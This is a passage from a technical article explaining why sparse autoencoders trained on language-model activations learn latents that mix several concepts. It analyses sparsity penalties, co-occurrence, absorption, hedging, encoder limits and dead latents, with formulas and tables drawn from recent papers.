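| 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.037 | $\lambda = 1.85$ |

A $\lambda$ of 0.5 is a heavy penalty on this scale, since it shrinks even a perfectly aligned latent's activation by 25%, but it reduces the reward by only 25% to 30%. For concepts of strength $m$ rather than 1, the effective penalty is $\lambda/m$, so it affects weaker concepts more.

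The last column of the table concerns what happens when the mixed latent turns slightly towards one of its concepts. Rotate it by a small angle $\delta$ (in radians) and let the encoder follow. The loss on one input with A plus one input with B then changes by about

$$(2c - \lambda r)\,\delta^2$$

If $2c$ exceeds $\lambda r$, any small rotation raises the loss and the mixture is stable. Otherwise the rotation lowers the loss, because L1 favours one strong match over two weak ones, and the latent can move towards A or B. At $c = 0.5$, the mixture is stable against small rotations in a narrow range from about $\lambda = 1.09$ to $1.15$, even though a latent for A alone would have a lower loss.

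So L1 breaks up mixtures of nearly perpendicular concepts but leaves mixtures of overlapping ones in place. Directions in large SAEs can be very close to perpendicular. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares the decoder columns of latents for words starting with "a" and particular second letters, in two SAEs for Google's Gemini. The median cosine was 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. At those angles, a $\lambda$ of about 0.38 or 0.024, respectively, would be enough to destabilise an even mixture of two concepts. However, training had already separated these columns. The comparison leaves out concepts that share a latent, and those may well overlap more.

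Breaking up a mixture leaves its latent with only one of the two concepts. The mixture is split only once a dead latent starts to encode the other concept, which has no latent until then.

With a different penalty, merging can give a lower loss than splitting. Lee and colleagues analyse a penalty that people add to make a picture and its caption activate the same latent. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared activations from the picture and the caption. For a single concept of strength 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$ if the two directions are kept separate and $\sqrt{1+c}\,\lambda$ if they are merged. At $c = 0.5$, merging gives the lower loss once $\lambda$ passes about 0.64, and above about 1.22 neither direction is represented. Under ordinary L1, merging reduces the penalty much less, because L1 adds up the two activations separately.

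### TopK and JumpReLU

Under TopK, both arrangements use one active latent per input, so their losses differ only in reconstruction error. Splitting therefore lowers the loss by the full $E_1$, which is $(1-c)/2$ per input when the concepts are equally common. The reduction is the same under JumpReLU as long as the latents fire, because the penalty is then equal for both arrangements.

TopK therefore favors this particular split more than L1 does. But it lacks the pressure that splits mixtures of nearly perpendicular concepts under L1. All this assumes that $K$ is at least the number of concepts present in the input. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that when $K$ is smaller, fully separated latents are not even a local minimum of the loss.

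### Other concepts on the same input

The assumption most likely to fail in a language model is that no other concept interferes. The error bound for Tang and colleagues' per-concept loss holds only if, on average, at most one concept is active per input. Even the sparsest SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* use ten or more latents on a token, which suggests that language models are far from meeting this condition.

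*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) breaks down the loss in a similar way without requiring that concepts occur alone. It assumes instead that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent fires for only one concept. The second assumption rules out multimodal latents, so we can't use this version to work out what splitting one would gain.

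Interference also affects the ideal encoder. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the standard SAE encoder can't always find the best activations when two or more concepts can be active together and there are more concepts than dimensions. The encoder rows that separated A from B above will also pick up other concepts. Some error then remains even with two latents, so splitting may lower the loss by less than it would without interference.

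The interference doesn't necessarily average out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to store which words occur in pieces of internet text. Words that occur together had directions that reinforced one another, so the interference was partly useful signal. For a mixed latent, the two-concept formula can't determine whether this effect would raise or lower the reward for splitting, because that could depend on which other concepts tend to accompany A and B.

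### When the two concepts occur together

The simplest interference comes from A and B themselves. Let $p$ and $q$ now be the probabilities of A alone and B alone, and let $s$ be the probability of both. For perpendicular concepts and no penalty, the same eigenvalue argument gives

$$E_1 = \frac{(p+q+2s) - \sqrt{(p-q)^2 + 4s^2}}{2}$$

Co-occurrence, like overlap, makes the best single latent a mixture. This happens for any $s$ above zero, even when the two directions are at right angles. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for a case where A occurs alone on 30% of inputs, A and B occur together on 10%, and B never occurs alone. Their curves have a minimum between the two directions, with or without an L1 penalty. The formula gives the best mixture an error of about 0.070 in this case, compared with 0.100 for a latent that represents only A.

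If A alone and B alone are equally common, $E_1$ equals $p$ for any value of $s$. Splitting helps only on inputs that contain one concept without the other. On inputs with both, the mixed latent already reconstructs them perfectly, using one latent where separate latents would need two.

A sparsity penalty can make the first premise false. Suppose concepts A and B are perpendicular and equally common on their own, with $\lambda = 0.5$ under L1. On an input with one concept, splitting lowers the loss by 0.354, as in the table. On an input with both, the two pure latents have a loss of 0.875 and the mixed one has 0.645, so splitting raises the loss by 0.230. The mixed latent therefore has the lower average loss once about 61% of the inputs that contain either concept contain both, though unrelated concepts would be unlikely to occur together that often. Such a latent still fires on A without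 B and on B without A, so it can be multimodal in the strict sense even though replacing it with two pure latents would raise the loss.

Mencattini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting active latents. When two concepts are both present, a joint latent represents them with one active latent instead of two. In their three-concept example with two latents, replacing B's latent with one for A and B together helps only if A and B occur together more often than B occurs without A. They stress that this condition depends on joint occurrence rather than correlation, since two common concepts can often occur together without being correlated.

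When B never occurs without A, the loss can be lower than with either pure or fully mixed latents if the latent for B also carries a share $\delta$ of A's direction and A's own latent fires by $\delta$ less when both are present. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows that this reduces the L1 penalty, because the expected sum of activations falls by $\delta$ times the probability that both concepts occur. That calculation keeps B's activation at 1 while its decoder column gets longer. If columns must have length one, the reduction at $\delta = 1$ is $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59, per input with both concepts, instead of 1.

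If two concepts always occur together and their strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ keep a fixed ratio, one latent along $z_1 a + z_2 b$ reconstructs every input exactly, so adding a second doesn't improve reconstruction. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) points out that, for perpendicular concepts, the single latent has an activation of $\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$, which is less than the $z_1 + z_2$ that two latents would need under L1. Under TopK, it uses one of the $K$ places instead of two. If the ratio varies, the reconstruction is no longer exact, because a single decoder column can't change direction from one input to the next. With a fixed ratio, the activations are all multiples of one vector, so no SAE could recover the two separate concepts from them.

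## How sparsity limits reward mixed latents

When two concepts often occur together, one latent for both can give a lower loss than two separate ones. Mencattini and colleagues extend this into a general case that mixed latents are the best response to a sparsity limit and not a failure of training. The case needs three premises:

- Training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active latents.
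- Some concepts occur together.
- The SAE can't give every concept on an input its own active latent, either because it has too few latents or because too few may fire at once.

Dead latents put the last premise in doubt.

### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, asks how short a message can be if the receiver tolerates a given amount of error. Mencattini and colleagues treat an SAE as such a message. The sender transmits the latent activations, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the original. The rate $R$ is the SAE's L0 and the distortion $D$ is its mean squared error. With their polysemanticity score $P$ as a third quantity, they define

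$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \text{the lowest } R \text{ of any SAE with } D \le D_0 \text{ and } P \le P_0$$

Lowering $P_0$ only removes SAEs from the allowed set, so the lowest achievable L0 either rises or stays the same. This holds for any data and any SAE design, but it proves little because it includes the case in which purity doesn't increase L0.

To work out the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concept directions are perpendicular and have length one, that a concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and that biases are zero. Each latent's column is a plain sum of concept directions, and the SAE adds it either in full or not at all. If every latent stands for a single concept and fires only when that concept is present, then

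$$D + R = \text{the average number of concepts present on an input}$$

Each concept present in an input either has an active latent, which adds 1 to L0, or has none, which adds 1 to the squared error. A pure latent therefore removes one unit of error for each unit of L0 it adds, while a joint latent for A and B removes two units of error for one unit of L0 on inputs that contain both.

### Three concepts and two latents

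Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, and an SAE with two latents that can both fire at once. A is the rarest concept, so the best pure SAE has latents for B and C. The alternative replaces B's latent with a joint one that adds A and B and fires only when both are present. The frequencies below are invented for illustration.

| Concepts present | Share of inputs | Error, latents for B and C | Error, latents for A+B and C |
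|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 15% | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 2% | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| None | 53% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average error** | | **0.20** | **0.11** |

Mencattini and colleagues prove that the joint latent wins exactly when

$$p_{AB} + p_{ABC} > p_B + p_{BC}$$

where each $p$ is the share of inputs that contain those concepts and no others. The left side counts the inputs that the joint latent repairs, and the right side counts the ones it spoils. Here the sides are 0.16 and 0.07, and their difference of 0.09 is the gap between the two average errors.

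The joint latent also lowers L0, from 0.48 to 0.41. An input contains 0.68 concepts on average, so pure latents that matched the joint latent's error of 0.11 would need an L0 of at least 0.68 − 0.11 = 0.57. Mencattini and colleagues call this extra L0 a tax on monosemanticity. Their theorem assumes that no pure SAE can match the best mixed one within the same L0, so it gives the size of the extra L0 in cases where mixing is already better.

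### Adding a spare latent

Giving this example a third latent makes it more like an SAE with dead latents. The next table shows the lowest average error with pure latents only and with one latent reserved for A+B.

| Latents | Most that may fire at once | Pure latents only | Including A+B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

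With three latents, two of which may fire, pure latents do better than mixed ones and get only the 1% of inputs that contain all three concepts wrong. If only one latent may fire, the joint latent does much better, even though every concept could have its own latent. Unused latents therefore remove the reward for mixing only if enough latents may fire at once. The theory concludes that polysemanticity is a property of the data and that a different architecture or optimiser can't reduce it without a trade-off. This conclusion holds only if there is a tight limit on either the total number of latents or the number that may fire.

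Mencattini and colleagues tested the trade-off on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions and about 0.6 concepts present per input. They trained TopK SAEs with $K$ from 1 to 8, added a penalty on polysemanticity with a weight between 0 and 100, and repeated the runs with seven random seeds. At a given limit on $K$, less polysemantic SAEs had higher error, and at a given limit on error, they had higher L0. Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the experiment shows that the trade-off also holds outside the theory's assumptions, but it doesn't separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of overlapping directions.

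In a smaller run, training rotated an SAE's decoder columns from nearly pure directions into mixtures. Four concepts, each present on 20% of inputs, shared two dimensions, and the SAE had three latents with $K = 2$. As the columns rotated, the error fell below the lowest error that pure latents could reach. This SAE had fewer latents than concepts, so it had no spare capacity.

### Co-occurring concepts and unrelated ones

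If A and B never occur together, $p_{AB}$ and $p_{ABC}$ are both zero and the inequality can't hold. The theory therefore explains composite latents, which combine concepts that occur together, but not multimodal latents, which fire on concepts that occur separately. For example, it doesn't explain a latent that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, unless text about one often mentions the other.

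That result partly comes from the assumption that a latent fires fully or not at all. If the joint latent in the example can also fire at half strength on A alone or B alone, its error on those inputs falls from 1 to ½, and the average error falls from 0.11 to 0.055. Firing on each concept without the other makes the latent multimodal.

A latent for "A or B" and a latent for "A and B" can share an encoder direction. With an encoder row of $a + b$, an input with one of the concepts gives a pre-activation of 1, and an input with both gives 2. A threshold below 1 produces the "or" latent, and a threshold between 1 and 2 produces the "and" latent. Co-occurrence can therefore lead to latents that fire on either concept, but only for pairs that sometimes occur together. In the synthetic SAEs of Zhang and Wang, "or" pairs described the latents much better than "and" pairs did, and many of those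 SAEs had several latents per concept. The inequality would explain the opposite pattern better.

### When L0 is set too low

A tight limit on active latents rewards mixing concepts even in a wide SAE, so it matters whether real SAEs have such a limit. In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso first studied this effect on artificial data, using SAEs with exactly one latent per concept.

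Their smallest test had five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts. When they started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that solution, and the columns of the other four latents each took on a positive share of the first concept. When they made the correlations negative, the shares became negative too. The loss itself rewarded this mixing, which a bad starting point can't explain because training began at the correct solution.

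Suppose that when B's latent fires, there is a probability $r$ that concept A is present but has no active latent. If B's column contains none of A, the average squared error along A's direction is $r$. If it contains a share $s$, the error is $r(1-s)^2 + (1-r)s^2$, which is lowest at $s = r$, where it equals $r(1-r)$. Including some of A in B's column therefore lowers the error. The decoder offset can add a fixed amount of A to every reconstruction, so B's column only has to supply the difference between A's probability with B and without it. That difference is positive for correlated concepts and negative for anticorrelated ones.

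A larger test had 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present on each input. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every concept correctly. At 18 it learned many correct latents and some mixed ones, and at 5 every latent was mixed, especially those for common concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE with the true concept directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. Allowing too few latents to be active on each input is therefore enough to cause mixing, even when the SAE has a latent available for every concept.

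These SAEs, however, had no unused latents. In the five-concept test, each latent still mainly tracked one concept but also included parts of the concepts correlated with it. This differs from a latent that responds the same way to two unrelated concepts.

Nobody knows how many concepts are present on a token in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect measure. If latents are pure, most decoder columns should be almost perpendicular to any given activation, because most concepts are absent from it. Mixed columns overlap with many more activations. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked near the same L0, which supports the measure. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their limit on active latents is tight by this measure.

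The figure of 200 is rough. In one layer of Gemma, the measure stayed almost flat over a long range above 200. In another layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, so the best L0 may differ between latents. JumpReLU SAEs may be less affected than BatchTopK SAEs, because in the artificial tests their L0 stayed close to the true value across a wide range of penalty weights.

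Mixed latents can also persist after a low L0 limit is relaxed. Starting at an L0 of 2 and gradually raising it to the correct value of 11 produced an SAE with many wrong latents, whereas starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 produced correct ones. The mixtures remained at the end of the first run even though the loss no longer favoured them.

### Spare latents that become composites

Sparsity also affects how an SAE uses its latents when it has more of them than there are concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. With six latents, an SAE can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square activates two. With nine, it can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one. This halves L0 with equally good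 reconstruction, but the dictionary is less pure because each latent now encodes both a colour and a shape.

In the earlier example with two perpendicular concepts and an L1 penalty, a joint latent lowered the loss on inputs with both concepts but raised it on inputs with only one. An SAE with three latents can avoid this tradeoff by using two pure latents for inputs with one concept and the third latent for inputs with both. This lowers the loss by 0.230 on each input with both concepts and leaves it unchanged on the others. A one-step encoder can produce these activations. With a suitable bias, the encoder row $a + b$ fires only when both concepts are present, and the row $a - b$ fires only when A is present without B.

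When two concepts sometimes co-occur by chance, the best three-latent SAE under L1 has one latent for each concept occurring alone and a composite latent for both occurring together, rather than two pure latents and a dead one. Under TopK, the composite frees one of the $K$ active slots for another concept, which lowers the loss whenever there are too few slots to represent every concept in the input.

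Leask and colleagues looked for composites in SAEs of different widths by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. On GPT-2 small, latents whose columns had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every column of the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. The other latents mostly duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Swapping them in for the smaller SAE's own versions improved reconstruction and lowered L0 on average, as one would expect if larger SAEs encode the same information in fewer active latents. Some of the replacements were similar to several of the smaller SAE's latents, which suggests that each replacement combined those latents.

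The same study trained further SAEs on the decoder columns of existing ones to see whether the columns break down into simpler parts. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. This is weaker evidence of an error, because a network could have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to the directions for those concepts. In that case a latent for Einstein would be correct, and its decomposition would reflect how the network arranges its concepts.

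### Absorption

Absorption affects pairs of concepts where one implies the other, such as the word "short" and words that start with S. *A is for Absorption* describes an example in Gemma Scope, Google's earlier suite of SAEs for Gemma 2. In an SAE with 16 thousand latents and an L0 of 59, one latent detects words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead.

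The column of the "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent would, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the column, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the latent carries both concepts, and the model uses both.

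*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes the same effect with four perpendicular concepts and four latents. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. But when the second concept appeared only alongside the first, one latent fired at 1.42 on inputs with both, close to the $\sqrt{2}$ that a joint column requires, and the first concept's latent did not fire. If the first concept's strength varied slightly, its latent sometimes fired at 0.20, instead of its usual 1.14, to correct the reconstruction.

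Absorption occurred even when the implication was imperfect, with the second concept appearing alone 5% of the time. Under a weak L1 penalty, both latents still fired on inputs containing both concepts, though at altered strengths. When the penalty was four times as large, only one latent fired on those inputs.

Real SAEs show the same dependence on sparsity. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, kubadvorak measured first-letter absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width. The absorption rate rose from 0.010 to 0.127 as L0 fell from 445 to 22.

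Adding latents makes absorption worse. Chanin and colleagues contrast absorption with hedging in this respect, since absorption occurs when the SAE already has latents for all the concepts involved. Each new latent for a specific word gives the general latent another exception, so reviving a dead latent could add to the mixing.

Composites and absorption also raise a problem for the claim that sparsity explains why mixed latents persist alongside dead ones. When sparsity constrains the SAE, a dead latent could lower the loss by representing a common combination of concepts, and language models nearly always have another such combination to represent. An SAE at its lowest loss would therefore have few dead latents. When sparsity doesn't constrain the SAE and there are enough latents, dead ones can be harmless, but the loss doesn't reward mixtures either. In both cases, the best SAE has no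 latent that mixes two unrelated concepts while a dead latent could take one of them.

### Blaming the encoder

A rival account attributes mixed latents to how SAEs compute their activations. Sparse coding, an older method, searches for the best activations separately for each input. An SAE replaces that search with a single encoder that processes every input in one step, which is known as amortised inference. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as a fast approximation to sparse coding whose activations may differ from the best ones. O'Neill and colleagues proved that this approximation must sometimes fail. They also found that more elaborate methods of computing activations gave substantially better results than the standard encoder for little extra computation.

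Sun et al. (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, connect this gap to the faults of SAEs, including dead latents, absorption and the splitting of one concept over several latents. For an input $x$, let $z_a$ be the encoder's activations and $z_o$ the best ones for the same decoder. The gap is

$$\Delta(x) = \left(\|x - W_{\text{dec}}z_a\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z_a\|_1\right) - \left(\|x - W_{\text{dec}}z_o\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z_o\|_1\right)$$

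One experiment tested whether the encoder causes the faults by comparing the usual activations with refined ones. For each input, the refinement starts from the encoder's output and lowers the sparse coding loss in small steps, while the decoder stays the same. Adjusting $\lambda$ kept the number of active latents similar in both cases.

The paper also introduces a compromise, LocA-SAE, which sorts the latents into eight groups, each with its own encoder and its own limit on active latents. It sorts them by how widely the inputs that activate each latent differ in direction, which is a rough sign of how polysemantic the latent is. The following results come from Papernotes' summary of the paper, *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*.

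| Network and SAE | Activations | Normalised error | Dead latents | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | encoder only | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK | refined | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | eight encoders | 0.427 | 0% | 0.055 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | encoder only | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | refined | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.000 |

The drop in dead latents on Pythia suggests that some latents were dead because of their encoder rather than because their decoder columns were useless. The refinement chooses latents by their columns, so it can use a latent whose encoder row never makes it fire.

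The Pythia comparison has a weak baseline, though. A normalised error above 1 usually means that the SAE reconstructs worse than a constant guess, so nearly any repair would have helped. None of the measures counts latents that fire on unrelated concepts. According to Papernotes, the average gap shrank during training while the faults grew worse. Sun et al. take this as evidence that a better average loss doesn't make latents purer. It is also evidence against the gap being the cause, since the faults should then have decreased as the gap shrank.

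The absorption result on Gemma is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Absorption lowers the sparse coding loss, so a perfect search should keep it when the decoder already contains absorbed columns. Perhaps the encoder had been turning off general latents far more often than minimizing the loss required, or perhaps some other change in the refined activations affected the metric.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* provides evidence against the idea that a weak encoder causes absorption. Forcing each encoder row to equal its decoder column removed absorption in the toy data, even when ten concepts had to share nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was then no longer perfect. This constraint makes the activations less sparse. It also makes the encoder less flexible, which shouldn't have removed absorption if a weak encoder were the cause.

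*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for the encoder account, but on a different problem. SAEs often fail on concept combinations that were missing from their training data. Searching for each input's activations separately substantially improved performance on these combinations, even with an SAE's learned decoder, and partial versions of the search gave partial improvements. This shows that the encoder loses information that the decoder could have used. But a search can only choose among existing decoder columns. If one column lies halfway between A and B and no other column represents either, even a perfect search will produce the same mixture.

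### The shapes an encoder can detect

The encoder could still cause mixing by limiting which sets of inputs a latent can respond to. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) works out these sets for the common designs. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires wherever its pre-activation is among the $K$ largest, a region made up of several pyramids that meet at their tips.

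A ReLU latent fires on a half-space, and a half-space can't isolate every concept. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. Any half-space that contains the middle one also contains at least one of the others, so a ReLU latent that fires on the middle concept also fires on another. Adding latents wouldn't help because each would have the same limitation, which would explain why a latent can stay mixed no matter how many dead latents are available.

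Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin from the rest, but not those near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score of 1 for a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inseparable one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. SpaDE, the study's own design, reached 1 on both. Its latents respond to an input's distance from a learned point, and they compete because their activations always add up to 1.

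A second test varied how many dimensions a concept occupies, using five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK activated the same number of latents for every cluster and reconstructed a cluster well only when $K$ exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents for larger clusters. A fixed $K$ can therefore be too small for some concepts and too large for others in the same SAE.

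On activations from DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE again had the purest latents, with a perfect F1 score for a few of ten image classes, such as French horns and petrol pumps. These scores cover only the best few latents for each class, so they don't show how many of the others were mixed.

All the concepts in these tests were mutually exclusive, so the tests are relevant to latents for "A or B", which co-occurrence explains least well. Whether the explanation applies to Socrates and Los Angeles depends on how the network represents them. If each has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to most others, then inputs with that concept lie farther along that direction than other inputs, and a half-space can separate them. The limitation matters mainly for concepts that share a direction and differ in strength.

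The shape of these regions also affects how a mixed latent can split. A ReLU latent's region depends only on its own row and bias, so a mixed latent keeps firing on B until its row or bias changes. Under TopK, a second latent that matches B better can push the mixed latent out of the top $K$ on inputs containing B, even if the mixed latent's row and bias stay the same.

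## Whether the unused capacity is really spare

An SAE with thousands of unused latents can still have too few in use. In the three-concept example, the spare latent removed the reward for mixing because it was in use. A dead latent contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so an SAE with mostly dead latents may mix concepts for the same reason a narrow SAE does. One way narrow SAEs mix concepts is called hedging.

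### Hedging with a single latent

Hedging can occur when two concepts are correlated and the SAE has a latent for only one of them. That latent takes on part of the other concept's direction, because reconstructing both concepts imperfectly can give a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. Chanin and colleagues showed this in *Feature Hedging* with the one-latent SAEs described earlier. Concept A was present on 25% of inputs, and concept B's direction was at right angles to A's. They varied how often B appeared with A.

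| Relation | B's frequency with A | B's frequency without A | What the latent learns | Does more L1 help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A | Not needed |
| B occurs only with A | 20% | 0% | A plus some B | No |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | A plus some B | Yes |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | A minus some B | No |

The latent's column makes up for the part of B that a fixed decoder offset can't supply, as it does when the L0 limit is too low.

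The size of the mixture in the second row matches the earlier formula for concepts that occur together. A occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with B on 5%. Ignoring the offset, the best single latent contains 0.24 parts of B to one part of A. Its error is 0.038, versus 0.050 for a latent that represents only A. In the trained SAE, the latent's cosine with B was about a quarter of its cosine with A, in both the encoder and the decoder.

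A stronger L1 penalty helps only if mixing in B makes the latent for A fire on more inputs. With a positive correlation, a latent that contains some B also fires weakly when B occurs without A. An L1 weight of 0.001 didn't prevent the mixing, but at 0.1 the penalty for the extra firing outweighed the reduction in reconstruction error, and the latent learned A alone. If B never occurs without A, mixing causes no extra firing to penalise. With a negative correlation, the encoder contains a negative component of B, which can only make the latent fire less.

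Only the positively correlated case can produce a strictly multimodal latent, because only in that case the latent fires when B is present without A. Even then, it fires much more strongly on A. Hedging therefore explains latents with one main concept and traces of related ones better than it explains a latent for both Socrates and Los Angeles.

### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's concepts, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding latents to a trained SAE. An existing latent may encode part of a concept that has no latent of its own. If a new latent learns that concept, the existing latent should lose that part, and its decoder column should change along the new latent's direction.

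They start with an SAE of $L$ latents and make a copy with $N$ more. Both versions then train on the same further text, so that differences between them come from the added latents. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two versions' decoder columns for latent $i$, with all columns scaled to length one. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

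where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the $N$ new columns and $P_{\text{rand}}$ onto the space spanned by $N$ random ones. The second term estimates how much of the change would lie along the new columns by chance. The measure uses the decoder because absorption changes the encoder of the general latent but leaves its column alone.

Each SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 250 million tokens, then received 64 new latents and trained on another 250 million tokens. Widths ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far worse in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but never reached zero. Changing L0 from about 5 to 200 had much less effect than changing width, although BatchTopK SAEs showed somewhat more hedging at very low L0. BatchTopK SAEs also showed more hedging than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages mixtures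 of positively correlated concepts.

The fall in $h$ with width is more informative than its failure to reach zero. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of an arbitrary vector. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new columns and the changes in old ones probably favour those directions. If so, they would overlap by chance more than the random columns suggest, and $h$ would be positive even without hedging. $h$ also depends on how many latents are added, rising until $N$ reaches about 250.

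Hedging degree, $h$, doesn't distinguish a trace of a correlated concept from an even mixture of two unrelated ones. If a latent halfway between A and B turned towards A after a new latent took over B, $h$ would rise too. This makes $h$ useful for the puzzle of mixed latents, because it would detect both kinds of repair.

Chanin and colleagues also trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma-2-2B, then continued training it with and without one extra latent. The new latent came to fire on references to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. Of the existing latents, number 3094 lost the largest component along the new latent's direction. It fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking CSS files.

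This is how an added latent should repair hedging, since the specific concept moved out of a related latent that had partly encoded it. It is one example, chosen because it showed the largest loss, but a random change would be unlikely to affect such a closely related latent. Because the two concepts are related, the example doesn't show that an extra latent will separate unrelated ones. Nobody chose what the new latent would represent, so it could have encoded any other concept and left latent 3094 unchanged.

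### Effective width

Deleting a dead latent doesn't change the reconstruction of any sampled input, so an SAE's effective width is its number of live latents. In the earlier example from Simon and colleagues, 9,600 of the 32,000 latents are live, so the SAE may hedge about as much as one that started with 9,600. Its effective width may be even smaller if some of the live latents duplicate one another.

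This is an inference, because Chanin and colleagues varied the total width, not the share of dead latents. Their method does show that adding latents isn't enough to raise the effective width, because most of the new latents died quickly under a high L1 penalty. They had to lower the penalty and then raise it again gradually.

Artificial data gives more direct evidence that dead latents make the others worse. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known concepts, about 34 of which are present in an average input. The concepts vary in frequency, and many are correlated or occur only with a more general concept. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are concepts.

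The best design was a Matryoshka SAE, in which increasingly large groups of latents must each reconstruct the input on their own. It reached an F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest concept. Its scores dropped at low L0, apparently because of dead latents. For comparison, simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contained enough information to separate these concepts much better than the SAE did.

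Strengthening the correlations between concepts improved reconstruction but slightly lowered the F1 scores, as expected from hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the mixing partly to the shortage of latents, but the data also contained overlapping directions and hierarchies, so the scores don't show how much of the mixing a wider SAE would remove.

The number of latents an SAE uses can grow much more slowly than the number it has. *ELROND* (2026) reports this for SAEs trained on gradients from an image-generating diffusion model. With 32 active latents per input, an SAE with 2,048 latents used 1,497 of them at least once. One with 16,384 used 4,488, and one with 65,536 used 9,228. From the smallest SAE to the largest, the total number of latents grew 32-fold, while the number used grew about sixfold.

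The dataset contained only 50,000 gradients, all for the concept "monster", so the largest of these SAEs had more latents than training examples. Many of its unused latents may have had nothing left to represent. A low effective width is a problem only if the data contain further concepts that the SAE doesn't capture.

### Whether enough latents would prevent mixing

In the toy model, a second latent prevented hedging, even at the weak L1 penalty at which a single latent had hedged. One could object that a wide SAE with dead latents also has enough latents, so a shortage can't explain why some of them encode two concepts.

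The objection assumes that every latent in the dictionary is usable, including the dead ones. In the toy experiment, both latents were in use by the end. The experiment therefore shows that the mixture disappears once a second latent represents the other concept, but not whether a dead latent would ever start to represent it. If anything, the result supports the view that mixed latents persist because dead latents are not available in practice.

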